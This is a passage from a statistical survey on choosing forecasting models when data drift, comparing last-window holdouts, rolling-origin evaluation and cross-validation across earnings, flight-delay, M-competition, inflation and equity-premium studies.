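They also tried the procedure on monthly changes in London house prices, choosing a model on 2015 data and checking the choice on 2016 data. The 2015 winner won again at four of six horizons. The other two were three and four months ahead, where the adaptive candidate won in 2015 but the fixed candidate's squared error was only about 3% higher. In 2016 the adaptive candidate's error was 24% and 35% higher than the fixed one's. Requiring the adaptive candidate to win by 5% would have prevented both mistakes, though this is only one series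 and one pair of years.

### A lasting change: US earnings

Baranovski's first real dataset is the Current Population Survey for the earnings years 1975 to 2025, with about 8,000 to 15,000 full-time workers a year. Each candidate model predicts the logarithm of a worker's hourly wage from one characteristic: education, sex, age, marital status, or race and Hispanic origin. Sex was the best predictor up to 1982, and education has been the best since.

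With a sample of 2,000 workers a year, the last-window holdout adapted first. Its regret was high only in 1983, when the newest validation year was 1982 and the sex model still had the lower error in that year. After 1983 its regret stayed below 0.0025. With equal weights on all validation years, regret peaked at 0.012 in 1987, about 4% of a typical squared error of 0.28, and the choice didn't settle on the education model until 1990. With weights that halve every five years, the choice settled on that model in 1988.

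Only the three folds validated on 1980, 1981 and 1982 favoured sex. They outweighed the later folds for so long because education's lead was only 0.005 in 1983 and did not reach 0.02 until 1990.

Smaller samples reversed the result. With 100 or fewer workers a year, the last-window holdout had three to four times the regret of the halving weights. The contrast is even sharper for 1986 to 2025, the years that Baranovski could compare for every length of training window. These are the average regrets for those years, in thousandths:

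| Workers per year | Last window only | Weights halving every five years | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.8 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 2,000 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

With 50 workers a year, even weighting the folds equally did much better than the last-window holdout, although the score still included the three misleading folds.

The choice of years affects how poorly equal weights appear to perform. Baranovski first planned to begin in 1990, then moved the start to 1981 after finding that the best predictor changed in 1983. Starting in 1990 would have missed nearly all the years in which equal weights led to the wrong choice. The length of the training window also matters. With ten years of training data and 2,000 workers a year, all the weightings came within 0.0001 of each other, probably because the first validation year was 1985, after the best predictor had changed.

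### Short-lived changes: US flight delays

Baranovski chose the second dataset to test temporary changes. It covers US domestic flights from 2010 to 2025, usually 400,000 to 650,000 a month. Each candidate predicts a flight's arrival delay from its departure hour, carrier, origin, destination or day of the week. Departure hour was the best predictor in 137 of 186 months. In the other 49, another predictor was better by a median of 3.3 squared minutes. Departure hour's lead reached 88 squared minutes in summer.

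With a sample of 2,000 flights a month, equal weights selected the departure-hour model every time. The last-window holdout had an average regret 1.1 higher than equal weights. It did worse in every calendar month from December to June and better only in September and October, just after the departure-hour model's summer lead ended.

Noise explains part of that gap. When Baranovski removed the validation noise by scoring every fold on all the flights in its month, the gap shrank to 0.35. This gap remained because the best model in the latest month was different from the best model in the next month. With 250 flights a month the gap was 5.6, so noise probably accounts for most of the loss at that sample size. The candidates' squared errors ranged from 355 to 1,452, so a gap of 0.35 is less than 0.1% of the total error.

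The halving weights were close to the best choice with 2,000 or more flights a month, but with 250 their regret was 2.4 times that of the best weights. Weighting by season did not help because a candidate that briefly took the lead from departure hour in one month was best in the same month a year later only 12% of the time.

All the methods did badly with 100 or fewer flights a month. With so few, the candidates trained on at most 500 flights, which is not enough to estimate an average delay for each of 19 departure hours or 31 airport groups. Day of the week has only seven groups, and at 25 flights a month equal weights led to choosing the day-of-week model about 97% of the time. Baranovski calculates regret using candidates fitted to all the flights, and so counts this choice as an error. A forecaster with only 125 flights to train on might well do better with the day-of-week model.

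### How long a lead has to last

The two datasets differ mainly in how long a new leader stays ahead. Suppose a challenger overtakes the usual leader for D periods and then falls behind again. Without noise, a forecaster who always picks the latest winner is wrong twice, in the first period of the spell and in the period after it ends. A forecaster who stays with the usual leader is wrong in all D periods. If the challenger leads by a during the spell and the usual leader is ahead by b afterwards, the first forecaster loses a + b and the second loses aD. Picking the latest winner is better if

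D > 1 + b/a

If the usual best model and its challenger lead by equal amounts, switching to the latest winner helps only when the challenger's spell lasts more than two periods. The 49 months in which departure hour was not the best predictor of delays fell into 21 spells, and 18 of those lasted only one or two months. Picking the previous month's winner would have been wrong in roughly 40 months, plus any in which one challenger replaced another. Always using departure hour would have been wrong in 49, which is not many more, and its mistakes would probably have been smaller on average because departure hour's leads were often larger than its challengers'. In the earnings data the change never reversed, so picking the previous year's winner was wrong for one year.

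For the distributor, the learned model led by 2 in quarter 5, and the baseline had led by 1.5 on average before that. So the learned model's spell must last more than 1.75 quarters on average. This is equivalent to the earlier 43% threshold, because a spell that continues with probability 3/7 each quarter lasts 1.75 quarters on average.

Noise makes it harder to improve forecasts by switching to whichever model did best in the latest period. With few observations per period, that model is often not the best one, so the forecaster also loses accuracy by switching in periods when nothing has changed.

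### Five papers a week, 200 sales a month

Han and colleagues tested their adaptive algorithm against fixed validation windows on two datasets that differ in both respects. The first task was to estimate the share of deep-learning papers among machine-learning papers posted to the preprint server arXiv, in each of 200 weeks from March 2020. The five candidates were the average shares over the latest 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 weeks, computed from 15 papers a week. The algorithm chose between them using five other papers a week. The remaining papers, typically 300 to 1,200, gave the true share.

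The second task was to predict the logarithm of apartment prices in Dubai in each of 192 months starting in 2008. The ten candidates were two kinds of tree-based model, each trained on five lengths of history. Validation used a fifth of the sales, about 200 a month on average. The table gives the average squared error of the chosen candidate. For the papers, this is the squared distance from the true share, in thousandths.

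| Validation window | Paper topics | Dubai prices |
|---|---|---|
| Latest period | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 periods | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 periods | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 periods | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| Whole record | 1.9 | 0.095 |
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |

These figures include the error that even the best candidate would have made. That error is the same in every row of a column, so differences between rows are differences in selection regret.

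For the paper topics, choosing on the latest week gave a typical error of about 8 percentage points, compared with 4 for a 64-week window. The share drifted slowly, and a single week supplied very little evidence. With squared error, choosing on one week means picking the estimate closest to that week's share, which can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% because it is based on five papers. In Dubai, each month supplied much more evidence and prices changed more abruptly. Shorter windows did better there, though choosing on the latest month alone was slightly worse than choosing on the latest four.

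The design favours short windows because the true errors come from the same week or month as the newest validation data, rather than a later one, so the latest window has no drift bias. Even so, the latest week was the worst choice for the paper topics.

Han and colleagues also score the same fitted candidates on every past period. A model trained on the whole Dubai record has seen other sales from 2008, so it scores better on validation sales from 2008 than a model trained only on the latest month. Long validation windows therefore favour candidates with long training histories, even if those candidates predict today's prices badly. Rolling-origin evaluation avoids this problem by refitting the candidates, so the poor results for long windows in Dubai may not apply to it.

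In most of these comparisons, the adaptive algorithm did about as well as a sensible fixed window. It did best in a simulation where the quantity being estimated changed a lot and the noise was low. When Han and colleagues raised the variance of the noise tenfold, longer windows became more reliable and the algorithm was only competitive with them.

### Controlled drift and the accuracy of the scores

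Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, varied the drift more systematically. He simulated autoregressions, setting the kind and speed of change, then held back the last 20% of each series and checked how closely eight validation methods estimated a model's error on that portion. This comparison does not measure how well the methods choose between models.

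In one experiment, the coefficients shrank steadily over a series of 10,000 values. When they lost less than about 6% of their initial size, every method except the last-window holdout had similar accuracy. For losses between 6% and 18%, methods that kept the time order and averaged several windows were the most accurate. For losses above 18%, a last-window holdout on the latest tenth of the data was the most accurate. With the loss fixed at 10%, cross-validation was the most accurate on series shorter than about 2,000 values, and the last-window holdout was the most accurate on very long series. When the coefficients rose and fell in cycles, the last-window holdout's mean squared error was nearly twice that of random cross-validation.

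This pattern agrees with the results on regret, which also show that the latest window is most useful when changes persist and data are plentiful. However, the pattern is only indirect evidence about ranking. Schnaubelt notes that a method with less variable scores usually selects better, but he did not measure how much of the variation competing models share.

Time-ordered validation also has a drawback that doesn't depend on drift. *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors* (2023) counts how often different procedures pick the wrong model for simulated series. Procedures that scored models only on data later than the training period did poorly, because they discarded everything after each validation block and so had less data to fit the models.

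### Simple candidates and artificial samples

None of these experiments compares a large learned model with persistence. Baranovski's candidates are regressions on a single characteristic, and the candidates in the paper-topics experiment are plain averages. The Dubai candidates are real learned models, but the experiment doesn't compare them with a simple baseline. Baranovski's measure of regret also leaves out the risk that a learned model has too little training data.

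The small samples are also artificial, because Baranovski draws workers and flights at random from very large files. This makes the observations independent. The weekly errors in a real 13-week holdout are correlated, so the experiments may understate the risk of relying on one short window. Baranovski suggests testing the methods on naturally small data sets, such as weekly case counts in an epidemic.

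There are also only a few real datasets, and Baranovski picked two of them for the changes they contain. He checked in advance that the best predictor of earnings changed during the record, and that the best predictor of delays changed and then changed back. These two datasets can show how each kind of change affects the choice of model, but not how often forecasters will encounter it.

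## Comparisons of validation methods on large collections of datasets

Experiments in which researchers can compute the best model cover only a few datasets. Other researchers compare validation methods on many ordinary datasets. They hide the final part of each dataset, use each validation method to choose a model from the earlier data, and score the chosen models on the hidden part. With many datasets, luck on individual ones tends to average out.

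In this design, the "best" model is the one with the lowest error on the hidden part, so a validation method that picks the model with the lowest true error will sometimes be scored as wrong.

### Ten validation methods on 3,111 series

Cerqueira and colleagues used 3,111 series of at least 500 values each. Most were daily series from M4, the fourth M-Competition, and they covered finance, industry, demographics and other fields. The candidate models were 50 versions of 11 learning algorithms, such as random forests, neural networks and penalised linear regression. Each model predicted the next value of a series from its recent values.

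Cerqueira and colleagues held out the last 30% of each series and used ten validation methods to choose a model based on the first 70%. The table gives the share of series on which each method selected the best model. It also gives the typical loss, the median percentage by which the chosen model's root-mean-square error exceeded the best model's.

| Validation method | Best model found | Loss, all series | Loss, under 1,000 values | Loss, over 1,000 values |
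|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-window holdout | 7% | 0.58% | 2.25% | 0.51% |
| Holdout from ten random origins | 8% | 0.35% | 1.40% | 0.30% |
| Rolling origin, growing window | 9% | 0.28% | 1.39% | 0.24% |
| The same, without the earliest folds | 9% | 0.35% | 1.39% | 0.30% |
| The same, with a gap before each validation block | 9% | 0.30% | 1.48% | 0.26% |
| Rolling origin, sliding window | 7% | 0.34% | 1.70% | 0.28% |
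| Blocked cross-validation | 10% | 0.29% | 1.34% | 0.25% |
| Blocked cross-validation with gaps | 10% | 0.30% | 1.28% | 0.26% |
| Random cross-validation | 9% | 0.32% | 1.30% | 0.29% |
| Random cross-validation, neighbouring rows deleted | 7% | 0.30% | 1.33% | 0.26% |

Guessing would find the best of 50 models 2% of the time. All ten methods did better, but each still missed the best model on at least 90% of the series. The resulting loss of accuracy was usually small, because another candidate was nearly as good. These losses are medians, however, and every method had much larger losses on some series. The middle half of the losses spanned 1.6 percentage points for the last-window holdout and 0.7 to 1.0 for the other methods.

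The last-window holdout was clearly the worst method, probably because it relies on a single window. Keeping the data in time order can't be the cause, because rolling-origin evaluation with a growing window also does that and had the lowest loss. A shortage of training data doesn't explain it either, because the holdout from random origins had a much lower loss even though it trained the candidates on only 60% of the available data, compared with 70% for the last-window holdout.

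Random cross-validation lost only 0.32%, so ignoring the time order did little harm here. The candidate models predicted one step ahead from the series' own past, the case where random splits can be valid, so the result may not extend to other models or longer horizons.

The single window in this experiment was also much longer than the distributor's, with at least 105 values compared with 13. It covered 30% of the available 70%, or 21% of the whole series. On series with fewer than 1,000 values, where the window held 105 to 210 values, the last-window holdout's typical loss was still 2.25%. A 13-week window would probably do worse with the same candidates.

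Cerqueira and colleagues also tried averaging each model's rank across the validation windows instead of its error, so that a single window with a very large error would count for less. This made little difference overall.

They recommend avoiding the last-window holdout unless the series is long. It is faster because it requires fitting each candidate once instead of ten times. On series with more than 1,000 values, the extra loss was 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, which some forecasters would accept if each fit of a large model takes hours.

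### The same methods as estimates of error

The validation methods differ more when the aim is to estimate a model's error. Cerqueira and colleagues contrast their results with their earlier experiment on 174 of the same series, in which random cross-validation gave the worst estimates of later error. Blocked cross-validation gave the best estimates on the 97 stationary series, while holdouts from several random origins did best on the 77 series whose statistical behaviour changed over time.

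Random cross-validation tended to underestimate errors. This probably did little harm to the rankings in the larger experiment, because all 50 candidates were learned models of the same general type, so it likely underestimated their errors by about the same amount.

Schnaubelt found a similar pattern in share prices. In each of 1,000 trials, he drew a random stretch of about five years between 1990 and 2015 and 250 companies from the S&P 500. The models predicted which shares would beat the day's median return, using each share's returns over periods of one to 240 days. As in his simulations, he checked how well each validation method estimated the error on the last fifth of the data.

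Random cross-validation was the least accurate method, and the time-ordered methods were the most accurate. The difference was around 10% of the error estimate. The trials are far from independent because 1990 to 2015 contains only about five separate five-year periods. The trials also do not test how well each method chooses between models.

### Choosing a forecasting method for each series

In *Simple versus complex selection rules for forecasting many time series*, Fildes and Petropoulos (2015) used 998 monthly series from M3, the third M-Competition, each cut to 126 months. Their 12 candidates were all simple statistical methods: persistence, persistence on seasonally adjusted data, versions of exponential smoothing, ARIMA models, and the Theta method, which had done best in M3.

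They first forecast from month 48 and then moved the origin forward one month at a time, forecasting up to 18 months ahead. The test period began after month 90. At each origin in it, they chose a method for each series by one of four rules:

- the best fit to past data
- the lowest past error one month ahead
- the lowest past error at the horizon being forecast
- the lowest past error averaged over all 18 horizons

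They compared these choices with using one method for all series and with averaging the forecasts of all the methods. They repeated the comparison for all 4,083 possible pools of two to 12 methods.

Choosing by fit worked badly throughout, and choosing by the average error over all horizons worked best. Choosing helped most when the methods in the pool made dissimilar errors. In pools of two to four such methods, choosing for each series by average past error beat using one method for every series in 88% of pools, and beat averaging the forecasts in 90%. These percentages don't measure how much choosing helped. The thousands of pools also aren't independent tests, because they share the same series and many of the same methods.

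The gains were modest compared with what was possible. Knowing the best method for each series in advance would have cut the error by 25% to 30% relative to the best single method. The best strategy that Fildes and Petropoulos found for the whole collection cut it by 4.7% relative to a standard version of exponential smoothing. That figure is probably optimistic, because they chose the best strategy by its results in the test period.

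Past performance was most useful where the methods' ranking was stable. For each series, Fildes and Petropoulos measured the correlation between the ranking at each origin in the validation period and the average ranking. It ranged from 0.01 to 0.91, with a median of 0.45. In the most stable quarter of series, choosing a method for each series cut the error by 8.7% compared with averaging the forecasts, but by only 1% compared with using one method for every series. On the remaining series, averaging the forecasts was usually safer. A forecaster can measure this stability before choosing a method, because it depends only on validation data.

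The results for persistence are the most relevant to the distributor. Persistence was one of the two worst methods over the whole collection, since it ignores both trend and season. But Fildes and Petropoulos found that on the series where it had beaten the median method during the validation period, it was again among the best methods in the test period when they measured errors relative to a benchmark. Its good record against more complex methods therefore carried over. That record covered forecasts from 42 months of origins, so it is weak evidence about a lead in one quarter.

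*Evaluation of Aggregate and Individual Forecast Method Selection Rules* (Fildes, 1989) had considered a similar choice. A company that compares a new method with an established one can use the winner for all its series or choose for each series separately. Fildes tested both approaches on 263 series with trends but no seasonality, and one of the methods, robust trend, was designed for such data. Fildes and Petropoulos report that using one method throughout works better when that method is dominant and stable, as robust trend was here. A distributor with hundreds of similar products could likewise pool their scores and make one choice, which would reduce the influence of luck in any one product's scores.

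### Dated tables and the cost of withholding new data

Many learned models predict from a table of inputs instead of a series' own past. A delivery company, for example, may predict arrival times from the route, the traffic and the size of the order. Researchers usually test such models on random splits, partly because the data has no dates to sort by. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 datasets from earlier comparisons and found 53 that might contain drift, but only 15 with the dates needed for a time-ordered split. Another 11 had leaks.

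Rubachev and colleagues assembled eight dated datasets from industry, including house prices, loan defaults and delivery times, and tested four models on both random and time-ordered splits. The ranking of the models and the gaps between them changed with the split. XGBoost, a widely used gradient boosting program, had a smaller lead over neural networks when the test data came from a later period. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that XGBoost may have benefited from leakage between neighbouring dates in the random splits.

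Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *HyperTime*, chose a model's settings by dividing each record into periods and scoring every combination of settings on validation data from each period. Among the combinations whose average loss was within 1% of the lowest, their method prefers the one with the smallest loss in its worst period. They looked beyond the average because it did not separate the leading combinations well. On an electricity dataset, combinations with equal and nearly minimal validation loss had very different losses on later data.

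They compared this with conventional tuning, which picks the settings with the lowest average validation loss, and with the program's default settings. On data about ships' power use, the average loss on later data was 1,109 for their method, 1,240 for the default settings and 1,476 for one conventional method that used randomly sampled validation data. Conventional tuning did worse than the default settings on two of the three tables they tested. Like the distributor's baseline, the default settings need no validation and are easy to overlook.

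Zhang and colleagues found that the conventional method led to better choices when its validation data came from separate periods. But choosing settings by performance in the worst period alone worked less well than combining that with average performance. The evidence covers only a few datasets, and on the city temperature table, one of three, the new method beat the best conventional one by less than 1%.

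Cai and Ye reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about random splits. They tested 11 learned models on the latest data in each of the eight *TabReD* datasets. The usual procedure trained each model on the older data and validated it on the window just before the test period. Choosing the validation data at random instead improved the models' test performance by 2.17% on average.

The main reason is that random validation lets the model train on newer data, which accounts for the 1.62% gain mentioned earlier for three of the models. Making the validation data more like the test data added another 0.59%. These gains do not mean that random validation is better at ranking models. A forecaster who refits the chosen model on the whole record benefits from the newest data anyway.

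Cai and Ye also tried validating on the oldest data and training on everything newer. The average gain was almost the same, 2.18%, and the scores varied less from run to run. Their standard deviation was 17% higher than with the usual procedure, compared with 154% higher for random validation.

Validating on the oldest data assumes that those data differ from the training data in about the same way as future data will. This may be acceptable for deciding when to stop training a neural network. It would be a poor way to compare a learned model with persistence, because the learned model would have trained on data from after the validation period.

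Zhang and colleagues found that random validation did worse than validation on data from several separate periods, while Cai and Ye found that it did better than validation on a single recent window that the models could not train on. They disagree about random validation, but they compared it with different alternatives, and neither result favours relying on the latest window alone.

### How long a held-out lead lasts

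Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, followed models over longer periods. They trained neural networks on all the data up to a date, scored them on held-out data from the latest period, and then scored the same networks on every later period. The three tasks were to identify a student's sex from American yearbook portraits taken between 1905 and 2013, to predict the star rating of an Amazon review from its text, and to sort scientific abstracts by subject.

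On the portraits, the leading convolutional networks, which detect local patterns in an image, scored 92.8% on held-out data and about 79% on later years. The smallest simple network, which has no built-in information about how images are laid out, fell from 69.3% to 62.3%. On the reviews, the lowest error among recurrent networks, which process words in order, was 0.68 on held-out data, but the family's error reached about 0.82 on later reviews. The error of a simple network that did not use word order rose from about 0.76 to about 0.84. On the abstracts, most kinds of network were about equally accurate and lost a similar amount of accuracy on later data.

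Holzinger and Colletti conclude that held-out accuracy does not predict how well a model will withstand drift. The scores support this for later error, since the models with the best held-out scores lost the most, but the evidence on rankings is mixed. Averaged over all later periods, the convolutional networks were still about 17 points ahead of the small simple network, compared with 23 on held-out data, while the recurrent networks' lead over the simple network had nearly disappeared.

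The models' ranking reversed for the most distant periods. This hardly matters on the portraits, because every model's accuracy was close to chance by then. On the reviews, the models with the best held-out scores were among the least accurate in those periods. A lead on recent data is therefore more useful to a forecaster who will repeat the comparison next quarter than to one who will use the same model for years.

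These held-out scores are also more optimistic than those from a last-window holdout would be. Holzinger and Colletti drew the held-out examples at random from the same periods as the training data, so the scores don't reflect any drift. A time-ordered holdout would have revealed some of the decline before deployment.

### What changes when one candidate is a baseline

Most of these experiments compare many learned models, which affects both main results of Cerqueira and colleagues. The low success rate reflects the difficulty of finding the best of 50 models, several of which are the same algorithm with slightly different settings. With two candidates, guessing is right half the time. The small losses also depend on the candidates, as Cerqueira and colleagues point out. A wrong choice loses little accuracy if the second-best of 50 models is almost as good as the best, but if the only alternative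 to a learned model is persistence, it loses the whole difference in accuracy between the two.

A wrong choice between two models can still be cheap on average. Suppose there is no drift, one model is truly better by g, and the measured difference between them has normally distributed noise with a standard error of s. The average selection regret is then

g × (probability that the noise reverses the ranking)

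As g grows, the forecaster picks the wrong model less often, but each wrong pick adds more error. The average regret peaks at about 0.17s, when g is about three quarters of s and the forecaster picks the wrong model 23% of the time. In the earlier example with 12 independent monthly differences, s was 0.58 and the baseline's error was 10, so the average regret could not exceed 0.10, or 1% of the baseline's error. With correlated differences, the limit rises to 0.16.

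Drift removes this limit. If the learned model beats persistence by a wide margin in the validation window but does worse afterwards, the forecaster will almost certainly choose it and lose the full difference in accuracy. The noise is also likely to be larger than in a comparison of two learned models, because the errors of a learned model and persistence are less similar, so less of the noise cancels out.

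The near-tie between the validation methods that use several windows may not hold either when a learned model is compared with persistence. In the rolling-origin evaluations that Cerqueira and colleagues ran, the first fold trained on only a tenth of the available data. That handicaps every learned model, so it may not change their ranking much. It doesn't handicap persistence, so including early folds could make persistence look better than it would against a model trained on the full record. Random cross-validation can favor the learned model instead, because only that model can gain from training on later weeks. A forecaster comparing the two should start the rolling origins late enough that the learned model has nearly as much training data as it will have in use.

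The gap in error between a simple model and a complex one varies considerably across the datasets of Rubachev and colleagues. Their simplest candidate was a linear model, which has parameters to fit but is much less flexible than the others. On weather forecasts, its error was 21% higher than that of the best gradient-boosting program, while the three gradient-boosting programs were within 0.5% of one another. Someone using a short validation window could easily pick the wrong one of those three, but would be much less likely to pick the linear model.

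On house prices, the linear model had a lower error than eight of the 17 other models, including random forests and several neural networks. On restaurant cooking times, the errors of all 18 models were within 2% of one another, so the choice of validation method would have made little difference.

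## The record in economics and finance: whether past winners keep winning

Economists have tested forecasting models on decades of data, which is long enough to see how the leading models perform later. They usually run a rolling-origin evaluation, divide the forecasts into an earlier and a later period, and check whether the models that beat a simple benchmark in the first period also beat it in the second.

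These periods often last ten years or more, while the distributor's latest window lasts 13 weeks. Scores over long periods contain less noise, but conditions have more time to change between one score and the next. The results are therefore better evidence about whether a lead lasts for years than about whether it lasts another quarter.

### Predictors of output and inflation in seven countries

Stock and Watson (2003), in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, collected up to 43 quarterly series for each G7 country, covering 1959 to 1999. Most were asset prices, such as interest rates, exchange rates and share prices. Each model forecast inflation or output growth from one of these series and past values of the variable being forecast. The benchmark was an autoregression, which used only those past values. Stock and Watson refitted both at every forecast origin and compared their mean squared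 errors over 1971–84 and 1985–99. They used revised figures for output, though asset prices are not revised.

One of the best-known predictors is the term spread, the difference between long-term and short-term interest rates. A negative spread is often read as a sign of a coming recession. In forecasts of US output growth over the next four quarters, the term-spread model's squared error was 0.48 times the benchmark's in 1971–84 but 2.51 times in 1985–99. In Germany the ratio rose from 0.51 to 1.09.

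The US term-spread model's own accuracy barely changed. The benchmark's root-mean-square error fell from 3.19 percentage points in the first period to 1.31 in the second, so the model's error must have been about 2.2 points in the first and 2.1 in the second. A forecaster who used the first period to predict the size of the model's later error would have been nearly right, but would have made the wrong choice by using it to choose between the model and the benchmark.

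Stock and Watson then counted how often forecasts based on asset prices beat the benchmark in each period. The table covers forecasts of inflation and output four quarters ahead, with 211 combinations of asset price, country and measure for each.

| Result against the benchmark | Inflation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Better in both periods | 6% | 10% |
| Better in 1971–84 only | 18% | 21% |
| Better in 1985–99 only | 29% | 16% |
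| Worse in both periods | 46% | 53% |

If success in the two periods were unrelated, 9% of the inflation models and 8% of the output models would have won in both, which is close to what happened. Inflation models that won in the first period were less likely to win in the second than those that lost (about a quarter did, compared with 39%). Output models that won in the first period were more likely to win in the second than those that lost (32% compared with 23%).

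Statistical significance was no better a guide to which predictors would keep beating the benchmark. Over the full record, 40% of all predictors, including those that weren't asset prices, were significant for inflation, but only 9% beat the benchmark in both periods when forecasting two quarters ahead. The significant predictors were no more likely than the others to do so.

Rossi and Sekhposyan dated the reversals more closely with monthly US data. Interest rates and the term spread helped to forecast output growth in the mid-1970s but lost their advantage in the 1980s, while capacity utilisation and unemployment kept theirs longer. The data available at the time showed much the same pattern as the revised data, but several predictors, including the Federal Reserve's policy rate, were significant over the whole period only in the revised data.

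### Whether noise explains the reversals

Some winners would lose their lead by chance even if every economic relation were stable. To find out how much change chance could produce, Stock and Watson fitted a model with fixed coefficients to each of the 788 combinations with complete data. They used these models to generate artificial histories, forecast them as they had the real data, and measured how much each relative squared error changed between the two periods.

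The middle half of the changes spanned 0.34 in the real data and 0.12 in the simulations, while the middle 80% spanned 1.00 and 0.27, respectively. The reversals that occurred were therefore much larger than chance alone would produce. A separate test rejected stable coefficients in 78% of the inflation relations involving asset prices and 71% of the output relations.

The simulated economies had shocks of constant size, whereas real economies became less volatile after the mid-1980s. The comparison therefore can't separate changes in how a predictor relates to output from changes in how much output varies. This distinction matters little for choosing a model, because either kind of change can reverse a ranking of models.

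Stock and Watson suggest several reasons why predictors fail, including new monetary policies, financial development and trade integration in Europe. They point out that it is much easier to explain a predictor's failure afterwards than to foresee it. Rossi describes a similar difficulty with the recession of 2007–09. The predictors that would have helped to forecast it were not the ones that worked in normal times.

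### Stock returns against their historical mean

The equity premium is the return on shares minus the short-term interest rate. A natural baseline forecast is its historical mean up to the date the forecast is made. Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, compared this baseline with regressions on predictors that earlier researchers had recommended, using US data that in some cases went back to 1872.

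They measured accuracy by an out-of-sample R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the regression's squared error to the historical mean's, with a small adjustment for the number of coefficients. A negative value means the historical mean was more accurate.

| Predictor | All forecast years | 1976–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Dividends relative to share prices | −2.1% | −15.1% |
| Earnings relative to share prices | −1.8% | −6.0% |
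| Firms' book value relative to market value | −1.7% | −29.3% |
| Investment relative to capital | −1.8% | −18.0% |
| Shares as a proportion of new financing | 2.0% | −15.3% |

The book-value regression did very well until the oil shock of 1973–75 and poorly for the next 25 years. The dividend regression performed best from 1937 to 1984. A forecaster in 1984 would have seen a lead built up over nearly half a century, although more than half of that lead came from the oil shock.

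Inoue and Kilian objected that holdout tests have low power, and other critics made the same objection to Welch and Goyal's results. Welch and Goyal reply that low power would produce a different pattern. If the relation were stable, the regressions should forecast badly at first, when they have few data to fit, and improve as data accumulate, but they did well early and badly late.

Welch and Goyal also tested a rule for choosing between models. Each year, it considered every combination of the predictors and used the regression with the lowest total forecast error to date. Its out-of-sample R² was −22.5%, far better than the −139% from a regression on all the predictors at once, but its squared error was still more than a fifth higher than that of the historical mean.

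Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, repeated the exercise with data through 2021 and added 29 predictors from 26 later papers. More than a third of the new predictors were no longer significant even over the full record, and half of the rest forecast poorly, so at most about a third passed both checks. Passing should have been easier because the data included the periods in which researchers had first identified each predictor. A small number still forecast reasonably well.

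### Inflation against a no-change forecast

Many models of inflation use the Phillips curve, the tendency of inflation to rise when unemployment is low. In 2001, Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian compared such models with a persistence forecast, which predicts that inflation over the next four quarters will equal inflation over the last four. Stock and Watson, in *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, report that Atkeson and Ohanian tried 264 versions of the models on US data for 1984–99. The models' errors ranged from 0.99 to 1.94 times those of the persistence forecast, so even the best model's errors were only about 1% smaller.

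The baseline's success was also temporary. In Stock and Watson's 2003 data, the same no-change forecast for US consumer prices had a squared error 19% above the autoregression's in 1971–84 and 21% below it in 1985–99. Past accuracy can therefore mislead a forecaster choosing a baseline, just as it can with a learned model.

Stock and Watson's reassessment used US data from 1953 to early 2008 and included 157 models. They concluded that the Phillips curve helped forecasts only in some periods, including the early 1980s, the early 1990s and around 1999, but not around 1985 or in the mid-1990s. It tended to help when unemployment was more than 1.5 percentage points above or below its trend. But they had estimated the trend with later data, so forecasters at the time could not have used this rule.

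Todd Clark and Michael McCracken warned that much of the apparent decline in the accuracy of Phillips curve forecasts could be due to chance. The years 1990 to 2003 contain only 14 non-overlapping four-quarter periods.

Stock and Watson tested the last-window holdout by using, at each forecast origin, whichever model had the lowest squared error over the latest four or eight quarters. The table compares these choices with a plain average of all the models' forecasts. The figures are root-mean-square errors for US consumer price inflation, divided by the error of their own benchmark, which estimates a slowly moving trend from past inflation and projects it forward.

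| Forecast period | Winner of last four quarters | Winner of last eight quarters | Average of all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–76 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 0.99 |
| 1977–84 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 1985–92 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 0.98 |
| 1993–2000 | 1.47 | 1.51 | 1.07 |
| 2001–07 | 1.63 | 1.43 | 1.29 |

In four of the five periods, forecasts from the recent winner were less accurate than both the benchmark and the average. The exception was 1977–84, when the winner of the latest four quarters did much better than either. Inflation rose and then fell sharply in those years, and Phillips curve models stayed ahead long enough for a recent lead to be useful.

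Another of their tests is closer to the distributor's choice because it had only two candidates, the benchmark and Robert Gordon's "triangle" model, which forecasts from past inflation, unemployment and supply shocks such as changes in food and energy prices. Choosing whichever model had done better over the last four quarters gave an error 2% above the benchmark's in 1985–92, 5% above it in 1993–2000 and 1% above it in 2001–07. Always using the triangle model would have given errors 7% to 16% above the benchmark's, depending on the period and the version of the model. Choosing by recent scores therefore avoided most of the extra error from the worse model, but it did not beat always using the benchmark in any of the three periods.

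With the full set of candidates, the same rule gave errors 11%, 47% and 63% larger than the benchmark's in those periods. A large set gives the forecaster many more chances to pick a model that had done well only by luck.

### Trading strategies after their backtests

Investors similarly choose between trading strategies by simulating each one on past prices. *All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared these simulations, called backtests, with later results for 888 strategies. According to LeCompte's summary, *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies*, the backtests covered 2010 to 2015 and the later results June 2015 to February 2016. Individual performance measures from the backtests explained only 1% to 2% of the variation in later results. For annual returns, the correlation between backtested and later results was negative.

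An R² of 2% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14. If the correlation is positive and the results are normally distributed, then of two strategies picked at random, the one with the better backtest will do better later about 54% of the time. Overfitting is one likely reason the relation is so weak. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that a developer who tries even a modest number of variants can easily find one with a high simulated return.

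However, eight months is a short time to judge a strategy. Suppose the strategies' expected annual returns have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and each strategy's actual annual return has a standard deviation of 15 points around its expected value. Even someone who knew every expected return could then explain only about 7% of the variance in returns across strategies over eight months. The low R² therefore shows that backtests were a poor guide to the next eight months, but it does not prove that all the strategies were equally good.

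### Evidence that some leads persist

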